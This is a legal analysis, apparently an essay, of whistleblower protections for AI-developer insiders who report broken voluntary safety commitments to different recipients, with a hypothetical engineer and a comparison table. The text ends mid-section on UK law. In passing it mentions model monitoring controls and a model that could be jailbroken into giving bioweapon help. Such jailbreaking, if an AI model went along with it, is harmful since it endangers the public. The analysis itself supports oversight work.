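# Are AI Company Insiders Legally Protected When They Report Broken Safety Commitments to Rival Developers, Industry Forums or Private Verifiers?

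## Whistleblower law and the question of who receives the report

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing. Most of these laws protect a report only if it goes to a recipient the law names, typically a regulator, the police, a legislator or a manager. An insider at an AI developer (an employee, contractor or former worker) may instead want to report a broken safety promise to a competing developer, an industry forum where developers share safety information, or a private verifier, which is a non-government body that checks whether a developer keeps its word. In the United States, whistleblower statutes usually do not cover reports to these recipients.

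British and European Union law can protect reports to a wider range of recipients. A British employment tribunal can protect a disclosure to almost anyone, but the conditions get stricter the further the recipient is from the employer and the regulator. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers some people who go public. Neither system treats a rival company as an ordinary recipient.

The gap matters because much of AI safety rests on voluntary commitments, which often no regulator is responsible for checking. American statutes tend not to protect reports to the bodies that have the knowledge or motive to check them.

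### At-will employment and its exceptions

In every American state except Montana, employment is "at will" by default. A company can dismiss a worker for any reason or none, and a worker who challenges the dismissal has to find a legal exception that applies.

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the research organisation LawAI, gives a good overview of the protections that do exist. Congress has protected particular groups of workers, such as railway staff who report safety violations, employees of food companies, and anyone who files a workplace-safety complaint. State law fills some of the gaps. California's matters most here because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Its general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects workers who report a violation of any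 law or regulation to the government or within the company.

Judges have also created a doctrine that bars employers from firing someone for a reason that goes against a clearly established public policy. The doctrine varies widely between states and depends heavily on the facts. LawAI points out that even a worker with a lawyer will often struggle to predict whether it applies.

That uncertainty is harmful because the law typically does not stop a dismissal. It lets the worker sue or complain to an agency afterwards, and perhaps win compensation or get the job back. Someone deciding whether to send an email needs to know beforehand whether it is protected, and clear statutory wording helps much more with that than a plausible argument.

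### The four tests

Most whistleblower statutes can be reduced to four tests. A report that passes all four is a protected disclosure, and the employer may not retaliate against the person who made it. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, threats and loss of equity. A report that fails any of the tests has no protection under that statute.

- Who is reporting? A statute may cover the employees of one industry, as the railway law does, or of one employer, as the federal Whistleblower Protection Act does for government staff. Contractors and former workers are the people whom narrow drafting most often leaves out.
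- What are they reporting? California's section 1102.5 requires a violation of some law or regulation. Illinois law also reaches an employer's activity that poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety.
- To whom? The California statute protects reports to the government and reports inside the company. A report to a newspaper, a customer or a competitor is a different matter.
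- With what belief? The worker does not have to turn out to be right. Some provisions require "reasonable cause to believe", which a court judges by what a sensible person with the same facts would have concluded. Others require a "good faith belief", where honesty counts for more.

A worker who clears all of this must still show that the employer acted because of the report and not for some unrelated reason.

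### Recipient lists and recipient-neutral clauses

Legislators can write the "to whom" test as a recipient list, a closed list of the persons or bodies to whom reports are protected, as in the main protection in section 1102.5. They can also write a recipient-neutral clause, which protects reporting or objecting without specifying who must hear it. The best-known American example is in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on job discrimination, which bars an employer from punishing a worker who has "opposed" an unlawful employment practice but doesn't specify to whom the worker must express that opposition. Clauses that protect a worker for refusing to take part in something illegal are also recipient-neutral, since a refusal needs no particular audience.

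Suppose a worker emails a trade association about an employer's conduct. If the statute protects only reports to listed recipients, the email is unprotected because the association is not on the list. Under a recipient-neutral clause, the choice of recipient does not settle the case by itself, and the court must decide whether the email opposed an unlawful practice and whether the worker acted reasonably. The worker may still lose, because recipient-neutral clauses tend to cover a narrow subject (discrimination) or a narrow act (refusal), and a judge can read in limits that the text does not state.

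There is a serious reason for using lists, especially where rivals are concerned. LawAI argues that if the law protected every employee disclosure about frontier models, a company could acquire a competitor's model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and algorithmic secrets just by hiring away someone who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help bad actors or foreign powers reproduce it. Protecting only disclosures made through a single official channel would ease both worries.

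The argument is strong for weights and algorithms but much weaker for a two-line message that a safety control was switched off, which gives a competitor almost nothing it could build with. A recipient list treats both the same because protection depends on who receives the report, not on how much it reveals.

Whistleblower law may not protect a report of a broken voluntary commitment, whoever receives it, because breaking the commitment may not be illegal. A company that promises to run a safety monitor and then doesn't has not obviously broken a law or regulation. LawAI gives a starker example, in which a developer releases a model even though its own tests show that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round the safeguards), the model can give extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. An employee who reports this to the government has no protection under section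 1102.5 unless the company's actions violated an existing law. Depending on the facts, a false statement about the commitment may amount to fraud or mislead investors, or the conduct may fall under a statute California has since enacted for frontier developers, which directly covers some grave risks. The discussion below assumes that one of these laws applies, so that protection depends on who receives the report.

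### The Joint Commitment

The most prominent set of voluntary commitments is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Some lists of the signatories name SpaceX instead of xAI because, as NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) explains, xAI is now part of SpaceX.

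The document is short, one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four "layers", which amount to four promises by each company:

1. It will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep the models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
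2. It will empower an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and to see that the company fixes any problems.
3. It will bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same things from outside.
4. It will designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the work, receive reports from the control teams and the auditors, and make sure that repairs happen.

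The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and best practices, but they did not agree to inspect one another. Each firm answers to its own auditor and board.

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that the accord has no stated consequences for a breach. It also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which strongly implies that the steps are not law now. An employer's lawyer could quote that sentence against an insider to show that a breach of the accord does not, on its own, violate any law or regulation.

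The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December, when they met the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and because they set no date for the auditors to finish, a company could meet every deadline without a completed audit.

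The accord's text promises nothing to the people who would be first to notice a breach. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that quotes or paraphrases the document layer by layer, mentions neither employees who report breaches nor any undertaking not to retaliate against them. The closest provision is the board committee's duty to receive reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the auditors and evaluators. Someone on a control team might argue that this line of reporting includes them, but a colleague in another department who discovered the same fact could not. A right to report to the committee also does not protect an employee from being fired for what they report.

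### One engineer, seven recipients

In a hypothetical case set in the spring of 2027, an engineer at one of the six signatories learns that a monitoring control the company had promised to run was off for six weeks. During that time, the company told its external auditor that the control was running.

The lapse breaks the first promise of the Joint Commitment and perhaps nothing else. The false statement to the auditor is legally more serious because fraud and similar rules may apply to it, and it also undermines the only outside check that the accord provides. The engineer may have better evidence of one than the other. She might have seen the system logs herself but heard about the assurance to the auditor only from a colleague, and that difference could matter under a "reasonable cause" standard.

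She has some reason to doubt that an internal report will be enough. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored concerns about model security that staff raised months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That hack had set off the latest push for safety measures. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts the episode alongside the accord. One company's failure does not prove that internal channels fail in general, but people in her position are likely to have read about it.

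She could take what she knows to any of seven recipients:

- Her manager, the ordinary internal route.
- The independent board committee, if it has met by then. The accord gives it the task of seeing that the company repairs faults, though it may never have had a report from an individual employee.
- The external auditor, which has the most immediate use for the information because it is relying on a false statement. It is also a private body that her employer selected.
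- An industry forum such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of competing developers.
- A rival signatory. It made the same promises and may be paying to keep them, so it has a motive to care, and also a motive to exploit what it hears.
- The SI Force. Trump announced it on 4 October with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at its head, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported. Later that month it told the AI developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That instruction went to the companies, which is not the same as inviting their employees to write in.
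- A state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, who can investigate companies and take them to court.

Suppose she writes the same message whichever recipient she chooses. It gives the dates when the control was off, what the company told the auditor, and how she knows. At first, she attaches no documents and includes nothing about how the model works.

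## Checking the recipient against American statutes

The statute the engineer can use depends mainly on where she works. Developers based in California also have staff in New York and Illinois, where the whistleblower laws differ in ways that affect her choice. If her employer is publicly listed, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect her.

### California

The most specific protection is section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code. It came in with SB 53, the frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for giving information to:

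- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- "another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover, or correct the reported issue".

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" or a violation of SB 53. The first condition is hard to meet, because a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A six-week gap in monitoring that hurt nobody might not qualify as such a danger.

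A violation is easier to show. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a second analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that the act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If the monitoring control appears in her employer's framework, switching it off may break California law, even though under the Joint Commitment it breaks only a promise.

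She also has to be a covered employee, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition probably covers most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to the safety team. An engineer who maintains the monitoring system has a good claim to be covered, while a colleague in billing who happened to see the logs does not.

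That colleague would have to rely on section 1102.5 and show a violation of law. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), that section protects reports to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. Liu explained for the California Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* that the legislature added the internal recipients to the main anti-retaliation provision in 2013.

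In that case, a bartender complained to a nightclub owner about unpaid wages, and the owner fired her. The court held in 2023 that a worker can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it. So the engineer doesn't lose protection by reporting the lapse to the manager who switched the control off.

Neither California list includes a private outsider, and neither expressly protects going public, even in an emergency. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also questions whether "Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the federal one. This probably makes little difference to the engineer, because the US Attorney General would be a federal authority in any case, and section 1102.5 would protect a report of a violation to California's Attorney General.

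### New York

If she works in New York, section 740 of the Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) protects disclosure to a supervisor or a "public body", defined to include legislatures, courts, prosecutors, regulators and executive departments. It covers former employees and individual independent contractors, whom California's statutes mostly leave out. It also covers practices that she reasonably believes pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without SB 53's threshold of 50 victims.

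New York normally requires a worker to try to tell the employer, and to allow a reasonable time for a correction, before going to a public body. The engineer can skip this step if she reasonably believes that it would lead to concealment, or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. Her employer has just misled its auditor, which gives her some basis for believing both.

A separate clause protects a worker who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" the practice, and it names no recipient. If it covered objections sent to anyone, the list of recipients would have almost no effect, and nobody would ever have to notify the employer first. New York's legislature has also named outside recipients elsewhere. A neighbouring section for health care workers, published on the New York State Senate's website, lists news outlets and public social media forums. A court could reasonably infer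 that the legislature deliberately left these recipients, and rival developers, out of section 740.

### Illinois

The most promising wording for a report to an auditor is in Illinois's general whistleblower statute, not its AI law.

Illinois's general statute is the Whistleblower Act, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* substantially rewrote from January 2025. It protects a good-faith report of a legal violation or a serious danger if the report goes to a government or law enforcement agency. The rewrite added internal recipients. The current Section 15(c), *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, lists any supervisor, principal officer or board member, and a "supervisor in an organization that has a contractual relationship with the employer".

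An audit firm has a contractual relationship with the company that hires it, so on a literal reading the engineer could take her message to a supervisor there. Two other parts of the text make this less certain. The clause continues "who makes the employer aware of the disclosure", which seems to require that her employer learn of the report. The Act also defines a supervisor as someone who directs the worker's own work or has managerial authority to correct the violation, and an auditor can usually only recommend a correction.

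The drafters may have been thinking of agency workers, who often take orders from a client's staff. A literal reading would also probably cover more people than they intended. Anthropic buys computing capacity from Google, so a manager at either rival would work for an organisation that has a contract with the other. This would give a court a reason to read the clause narrowly. Even so, no other American statute discussed here comes as close to naming the outside auditor.

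Illinois's newer law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, imposes both whistleblower and audit duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027. The audit duty starts a year later and requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave this auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but let the developer restrict copying and impose confidentiality.

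Yet the law, which gives that private auditor access to documents, does not protect an employee who talks to the auditor, even to say which documents to request. Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* follows California's list almost word for word, adding only Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency.

Even when the recipient is on the list, the Illinois act also offers weaker protection than California's section 1107.1, because it doesn't provide for attorney's fees, a favourable burden of proof or temporary court orders. It states that it creates no private right to sue, and its civil penalties do not cover retaliation. The engineer would do better to sue under the older Whistleblower Act, which the AI law expressly leaves intact.

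### Sarbanes-Oxley and listed companies

The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers companies with publicly traded securities, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia. According to the text on GovInfo, it protects reports of mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, violations of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, and fraud against shareholders. Reporting a safety lapse is protected only if the lapse connects to one of these, for instance because the company told investors that the failed safety control was running.

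The recipients are federal regulatory or law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, and a person with supervisory authority over the employee. The last category also includes anyone else "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate, discover or terminate misconduct.

A state attorney general is not on this list, so the engineer could send her message to her safest recipient under California law and get no protection from Sarbanes-Oxley. To be protected under both laws, she would need to write to a federal agency.

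The "working for the employer" wording recurs in other federal statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* includes the 2009 economic stimulus act, which covered employers that received stimulus money. Its list of who could receive a protected report was much longer than the one in Sarbanes-Oxley and included inspectors general, courts, grand juries and heads of federal agencies, "or their representatives". A private verifier that an agency had appointed to act for it might have qualified as a representative. A verifier hired by the company would have had to count as "working for the employer", as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

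### The SI Force, the board committee and the auditor

Three of her seven possible recipients fall near the edge of these lists.

SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term. The Institute for Law & AI reads the term as broad on its face but thinks it may exclude members of Congress, and Luskin has the same doubt. It is harder to tell whether the SI Force qualifies, because no statute created it. According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), Trump set it up in a social media post to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. It reports to him and his chief of staff.

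An employer could argue that an "authority" must have power to act on the reports it receives, and that a coordinating group has no such power of its own. The engineer could reply that the legislature chose a wider word than "agency", and that the task force consists of senior federal officials. Her argument is stronger, but a court could reject it. She would have more difficulty under Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires the recipient to be a regulatory or law enforcement agency, and less in New York, where the definition of a public body includes offices and committees of federal bodies.

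She can avoid most of this by writing to the Federal Trade Commission. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force, and the commission is clearly both a regulator and a law enforcement agency.

The board committee qualifies as a recipient more easily in Illinois than anywhere else because section 15(c) names board members. In California she would have to argue that independent directors are persons "with authority over" her. They oversee the executives who run the company, and the Joint Commitment gives the committee the job of ensuring that repairs happen. But no director assigns her work or can discipline her directly. The alternative category, another employee with power to investigate, probably doesn't cover independent directors because they are not employees.

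SB 53 offers a safer way to reach the board. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting process for covered employees, update the reporter monthly and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, though they need not share a report with a director it accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the process, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees with reasonable cause for their belief. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, someone who uses the process properly on a weak hunch could lose their anonymity and have no claim under the section.

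California's wording nearly rules out the hired auditor as a recipient, since an outside auditor is neither an employee nor someone with authority over the engineer. New York's definition of a supervisor requires a person "within an employer's organization". Sarbanes-Oxley leaves more room, because "working for" is broader than "employed by" and the company pays the auditor to discover this kind of failure.

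The objection is that an external auditor is supposed to be independent of the company. Independence rules can be strict. The engrossed Illinois bill, for example, barred the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and did not let payment depend on the result. A company could argue that an auditor under such rules does not work for the company, even though it works on the company's affairs. The company could add that Congress named contractors separately in the same section when it wanted to include outside firms.

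That separate mention was important in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Two people who worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds said their employers had retaliated against them. The Supreme Court, in the opinion on Justia, held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects the employees of a public company's private contractors, and it gave accounting firms as an example. So an employee of the audit firm who reported fraud at a listed AI developer might have protection against the audit firm. The decision does not settle whether the engineer may report to that firm, but she could cite its discussion of the scandals behind the act, because after Enron it would be odd to say that outside auditors have no role in detecting fraud.

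SB 53 gives the auditor's staff no similar help. Luskin lists external auditors among the people whom its definition of covered employee leaves out.

### How courts treat reports to the wrong recipient

In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing employees who audited the company's computer controls for compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley came to believe that managers were pressing auditors to give good ratings. They spoke to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, which published an article, and Boeing fired them for breaking its rule against unauthorised contact with the media. They argued that talking to the paper "caused" information to reach a recipient listed in the statute, because Congress and regulators might see a newspaper story. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected this argument because Congress had listed three kinds of recipient and the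 media were not among them.

If the men's argument had worked, the engineer could have made it about almost any recipient, including a rival that might tip off a regulator. After *Tides*, she would need a much closer connection between the recipient and a federal agency than a newspaper's readership provided. The statute protects someone who causes information to be provided to a federal agency, so reporting to an auditor that had agreed to forward her message to one might be enough.

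An Illinois decision under the older version of the Whistleblower Act, which did not cover internal reports, supports the same conclusion. According to the National Law Review, a police dispatcher had reported wrongdoing only to her supervising lieutenant. She argued that the information had also come out through the lieutenant's own court case against a captain, but the court held that such indirect reporting was not enough. The 2025 amendments would now protect her report to the lieutenant, but they do not say that a disclosure counts as made to everyone it eventually reaches.

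*Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) shows that a court will follow the clear text of a statute even when the employee's case is sympathetic. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, told senior management about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him. He had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which has stronger remedies. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator. Somers had not done so, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that he had no claim under the Act, even though the SEC had favoured a wider reading.

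Courts occasionally read a statute's list of protected recipients broadly. In *McNeill-Marks v. MidMichigan Medical Center* (2016), a hospital employee had a protection order against a woman who came to the hospital as a patient. The employee told her own lawyer about the encounter, and the hospital fired her, citing patient privacy. Michigan's statute protects reports to a "public body", which includes bodies created by state authority and their members. The Court of Appeals held that she had reported to a member of a public body, because the state bar is such a body and every Michigan lawyer belongs to it.

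The ingenious result in *McNeill-Marks* came from an unusual definition. California's statutes have no clause about members of public bodies, and an AI auditor does not become a member of a public body by signing a contract with a developer. The case also gives the engineer little reason to expect protection for a report to a rival.

Federal employees have protection that does not generally depend on whom they tell. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" of certain kinds of wrongdoing, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal had told a television network's reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some overnight flights. The Supreme Court held that the Act could protect him, because only an agency regulation had forbidden the disclosure,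 and a regulation was not a "law" for this purpose. The two Boeing auditors in *Tides*, by contrast, lost because they had gone to a reporter. The *Tides* court itself compared the two statutes. Congress had written a rule for federal employees that covers disclosures to any recipient, but had not written one for employees of listed companies.

### Clauses that name no recipient

A few recipient-neutral rules might still protect the engineer's message to an auditor, a forum or a rival.

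The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the federal government, protects employees, contractors and agents for lawful acts in support of a lawsuit under the Act or "other efforts to stop" a violation. Suppose her employer sells a model to a federal agency under a contract that requires the monitoring control, and keeps billing the agency while the control is off. If the agency relies on the auditor's certificate, telling the auditor looks like an effort to stop the fraud. Telling a competitor looks much less like one, since the competitor can't correct the invoice. The act must also be lawful, so the employer could argue that she isn't protected if her message broke a secrecy duty. The Act does not help her if there is no false claim on government money.

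Clauses that protect refusal may be more useful. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law, and New York and Illinois have similar rules. Suppose the engineer's manager tells her, before the auditor interviews her, to confirm that the control ran without interruption. If confirming this would make her part of an unlawful false statement, she may refuse. It would be strange for a court to protect her silence but let the company fire her for answering the auditor's question truthfully. The argument is much weaker if she contacts the auditor unprompted, and it does not help her if she writes to a rival, because the rival has not asked her to confirm anything.

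Illinois has a broader provision, section 20.1 of the Whistleblower Act, which treats as retaliation any materially adverse act against an employee for disclosing "public corruption or wrongdoing". It does not specify who must receive the disclosure. It is unclear whether "public" also limits "wrongdoing"; if it does, a private company's lapse might not be covered. Employees can sue only for violations of sections 15 and 20, so an insider could not bring her own suit under section 20.1. The state attorney general could bring a case, but that would depend on the office's priorities.

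Courts have also created a claim for dismissal against public policy. In California, the policy must be clearly expressed in a constitutional provision, a statute or sometimes a regulation. Luskin argues that this claim gives AI workers significant rights without SB 53's difficult thresholds. That seems right for someone who reports a serious violation to the government and turns out not to be a covered employee. It is less convincing for a report to a rival. In *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994), the California Supreme Court refused to let a worker bring the public-policy claim for age discrimination against a small employer that the discrimination statute exempted. An AI company would argue that judges likewise should not protect reports to rivals if the legislature left rivals off the list of recipients. New York's courts have not recognised the public-policy claim.

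Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees, with or without a union, who act together for "mutual aid or protection", and they may take their case outside the company. In *Misericordia Hospital v. NLRB* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld protection for a nurse who had helped prepare a critical report for the private body that accredited her hospital. The ruling suggests that Section 7 could also protect a group of engineers who approach a verifier about understaffing on their own safety team.

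The engineer in the example is acting alone, however, and her concern is public safety, not her working conditions. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board denied protection to two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because their concern was for the residents. Section 7 also excludes supervisors, which could rule out many senior engineers who manage staff, and it does not protect disloyalty. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. An employer could easily describe a private message to its main competitor as disloyal.

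### Adding a report to the attorney general

If an insider sends the same message to the state attorney general and a rival developer, her report to the attorney general is protected, but that does not protect the message to the rival. The company may be able to fire her for contacting the rival.

California's rule for such mixed cases is in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which the state's supreme court explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, a paint company's sales representative, said that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the company would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this internally. The company later fired him, and pointed to his poor performance. The court held that such cases proceed in two steps:

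1. The worker must show that it is more likely than not that the protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not be the only factor or the main one.
2. The employer can then escape liability by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even without the protected report.

SB 53 has the same two steps. The law deliberately places a heavy burden on the employer at the second step, but the employer may be able to meet it just by pointing to the employee's message to a competitor.

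Suppose the engineer writes to the attorney general on Monday and to the rival on Tuesday, and the company fires her on Friday. If the managers who fired her didn't know about Monday's letter, she probably fails at the first step, because they could not have been reacting to it. If they knew about both, the company will cite its policy on contact with competitors and try to show that it has fired other people for leaks. If it can, her claim is much weaker. But if it let earlier leakers off with a warning, or began looking for a reason to dismiss her only after the attorney general called, its defence is much less believable.

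She can also argue that the leak is not really "independent" of the protected report, since both recipients got the same message. The company can reply that it punished her for choosing to send that message to a competitor. Her other argument is that Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against someone who the employer believes "may disclose" information to the government. If the company fired her because it feared she would write to a regulator next, she could have a claim even though her message to the rival was unprotected. She would need evidence of that fear, such as an internal email.

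The result may depend on the state. New York gives the employer a defence if it acted on "grounds other than" the protected conduct, while Illinois requires that it acted "solely" on other grounds. Read literally, the Illinois defence is unavailable to an employer that was partly motivated by the report to the attorney general, even if it also acted because of the report to the rival. An engineer who reports to both may therefore be better off in Chicago than in San Francisco.

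Under Dodd-Frank, unlike the other statutes, a second report can protect an employee who is punished for the first. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court explained that someone who reports both internally and to the SEC can be protected even if the employer retaliates only for the internal report. That protection applies only if other securities laws already require or protect the internal disclosure. Those laws do not protect a report to a competing developer, so copying in the SEC would not protect it.

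The table applies these rules to the engineer's seven options. It assumes that, under each statute, she is a covered employee, the subject of her report qualifies, and she has the required belief. "Arguable" means that she has a real argument based on the wording, but a court could still reject it.

| Statute | Manager | Board committee | Hired auditor | Industry forum | Rival developer | SI Force | State attorney general |
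|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (section 1107.1) | Protected | Arguable | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Arguable | Protected |
| California section 1102.5 | Protected | Arguable | Unprotected, unless she is refusing to lie | Unprotected | Unprotected | Arguable | Protected |
| New York section 740 | Protected | Arguable | Arguable, through the objection clause | Unprotected on the likelier reading | Unprotected on the likelier reading | Arguable, with a strong case | Protected, usually after telling the employer |
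| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Protected | Protected | Arguable | Unprotected on the likelier reading | Unprotected on the likelier reading | Arguable | Protected |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Protected, but no private lawsuit | Arguable | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Arguable | Protected, but no private lawsuit |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies, fraud) | Protected | Arguable | Arguable | Unprotected | Unprotected | Arguable | Unprotected |
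| False Claims Act (fraud on the federal government) | Protected | Protected | Arguable | Arguable, but weak | Arguable, but weak | Protected | Arguable |

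## Checking the recipient against British and European law

If the engineer worked in London instead, the relevant whistleblower rules would be in Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996. A report must concern a subject that qualifies under section 43B and fit one of the routes in sections 43C to 43H. These routes also start from a list of recipients, but the last two can cover a report to anyone, including a rival, if the worker meets their conditions.

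### What a London engineer can report

Section 43B covers information that the worker reasonably believes serves the public interest and tends to show one of six things: a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. The danger can be to just one person and need not come from anything unlawful. So an engineer can report a broken promise that no law required her employer to make, if she reasonably believes that the missing control put people at risk.

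It also doesn't matter where the failure happened or which country's law applies to it. If switching off the control broke California's SB 53, the London engineer can rely on that breach even if no British statute imposes the same duty.

Breaking a commitment can also breach a legal obligation if the commitment was part of a contract. In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2001), a worker complained that his employer had not given him the supervision his employment contract required, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a contractual duty counts as a legal obligation. The ruling let workers turn private grievances into whistleblowing claims, and Parliament responded in 2013 by adding the public interest requirement.

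The Court of Appeal read the public interest requirement generously in *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017). An estate agent had alleged that his firm was manipulating its accounts to reduce the commission of about 100 managers, including himself. The court held that his own stake did not rule out a public interest. Tribunals should consider how many people the wrongdoing affects and how badly, whether it was deliberate, and who the wrongdoer is.

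The engineer would easily pass this test, since her employer, a leading AI developer, has misled the only outside body that checks its controls. She would find it harder to identify a contract that the developer has breached. The Joint Commitment probably isn't a contract, but the developer's agreement with the auditor may well require the developer to supply accurate information, and a customer's contract may promise that the control is running. If developers ever sign a binding agreement to check one another, a breach of it would be reportable under *Parkins*. California's section 1102.5 would be less useful in that case, because it requires a violation of a law or regulation.

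She need not be right about the contract either. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a worker who makes a reasonable mistake about what the law requires can still be protected.

### The employer, its parent and the channels it approves

Telling the employer is the easiest route, because section 43C adds no conditions to those in section 43B. Telling a lawyer in order to get legal advice is just as easy under section 43D.

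Section 43C(1)(b) gives the same treatment to a disclosure made to another person if the worker reasonably believes that the failure relates solely or mainly to that person's conduct, or to something for which that person has legal responsibility. This could be useful in London because the signatories are American companies, and a British engineer's contract may be with a local subsidiary. If the American parent ran the control and misled the auditor, the engineer could write to the parent, including the independent committee of its board.

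The same provision protects a message to a rival about the rival's own conduct. An engineer who finds during a joint test that a competitor has switched off its monitoring can tell the competitor, but the provision doesn't cover telling the competitor about her own employer's lapse. It also doesn't cover a report to the auditor in her case, because the auditor was the victim of the false statement. That would change if the auditor had known the logs were missing and signed off anyway.

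Section 43C(2) is more promising for private verifiers. A worker who reports to an outsider under a procedure the employer has authorised is treated as having told the employer. The section doesn't restrict who the outsider can be, so a company could name its auditor, an industry forum or even a rival. Staff who followed the procedure would not have to meet the stricter conditions that normally apply to reports made to outsiders.

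The engineer's company has hired an auditor but may never have told staff that they can report to the auditor. If the company told staff to cooperate fully with the audit, she could argue that this authorised her message. The company would reply that it had authorised only answers to the auditor's questions, not unprompted accusations. One sentence in the staff handbook would settle whether staff can report concerns to the auditor, so companies can largely decide how safe this route is.

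### Prescribed persons and the missing AI regulator

Section 43F protects reports to a "prescribed person", usually a public body that ministers have listed for a particular subject. The worker must reasonably believe that the failure falls within the body's remit and that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true.

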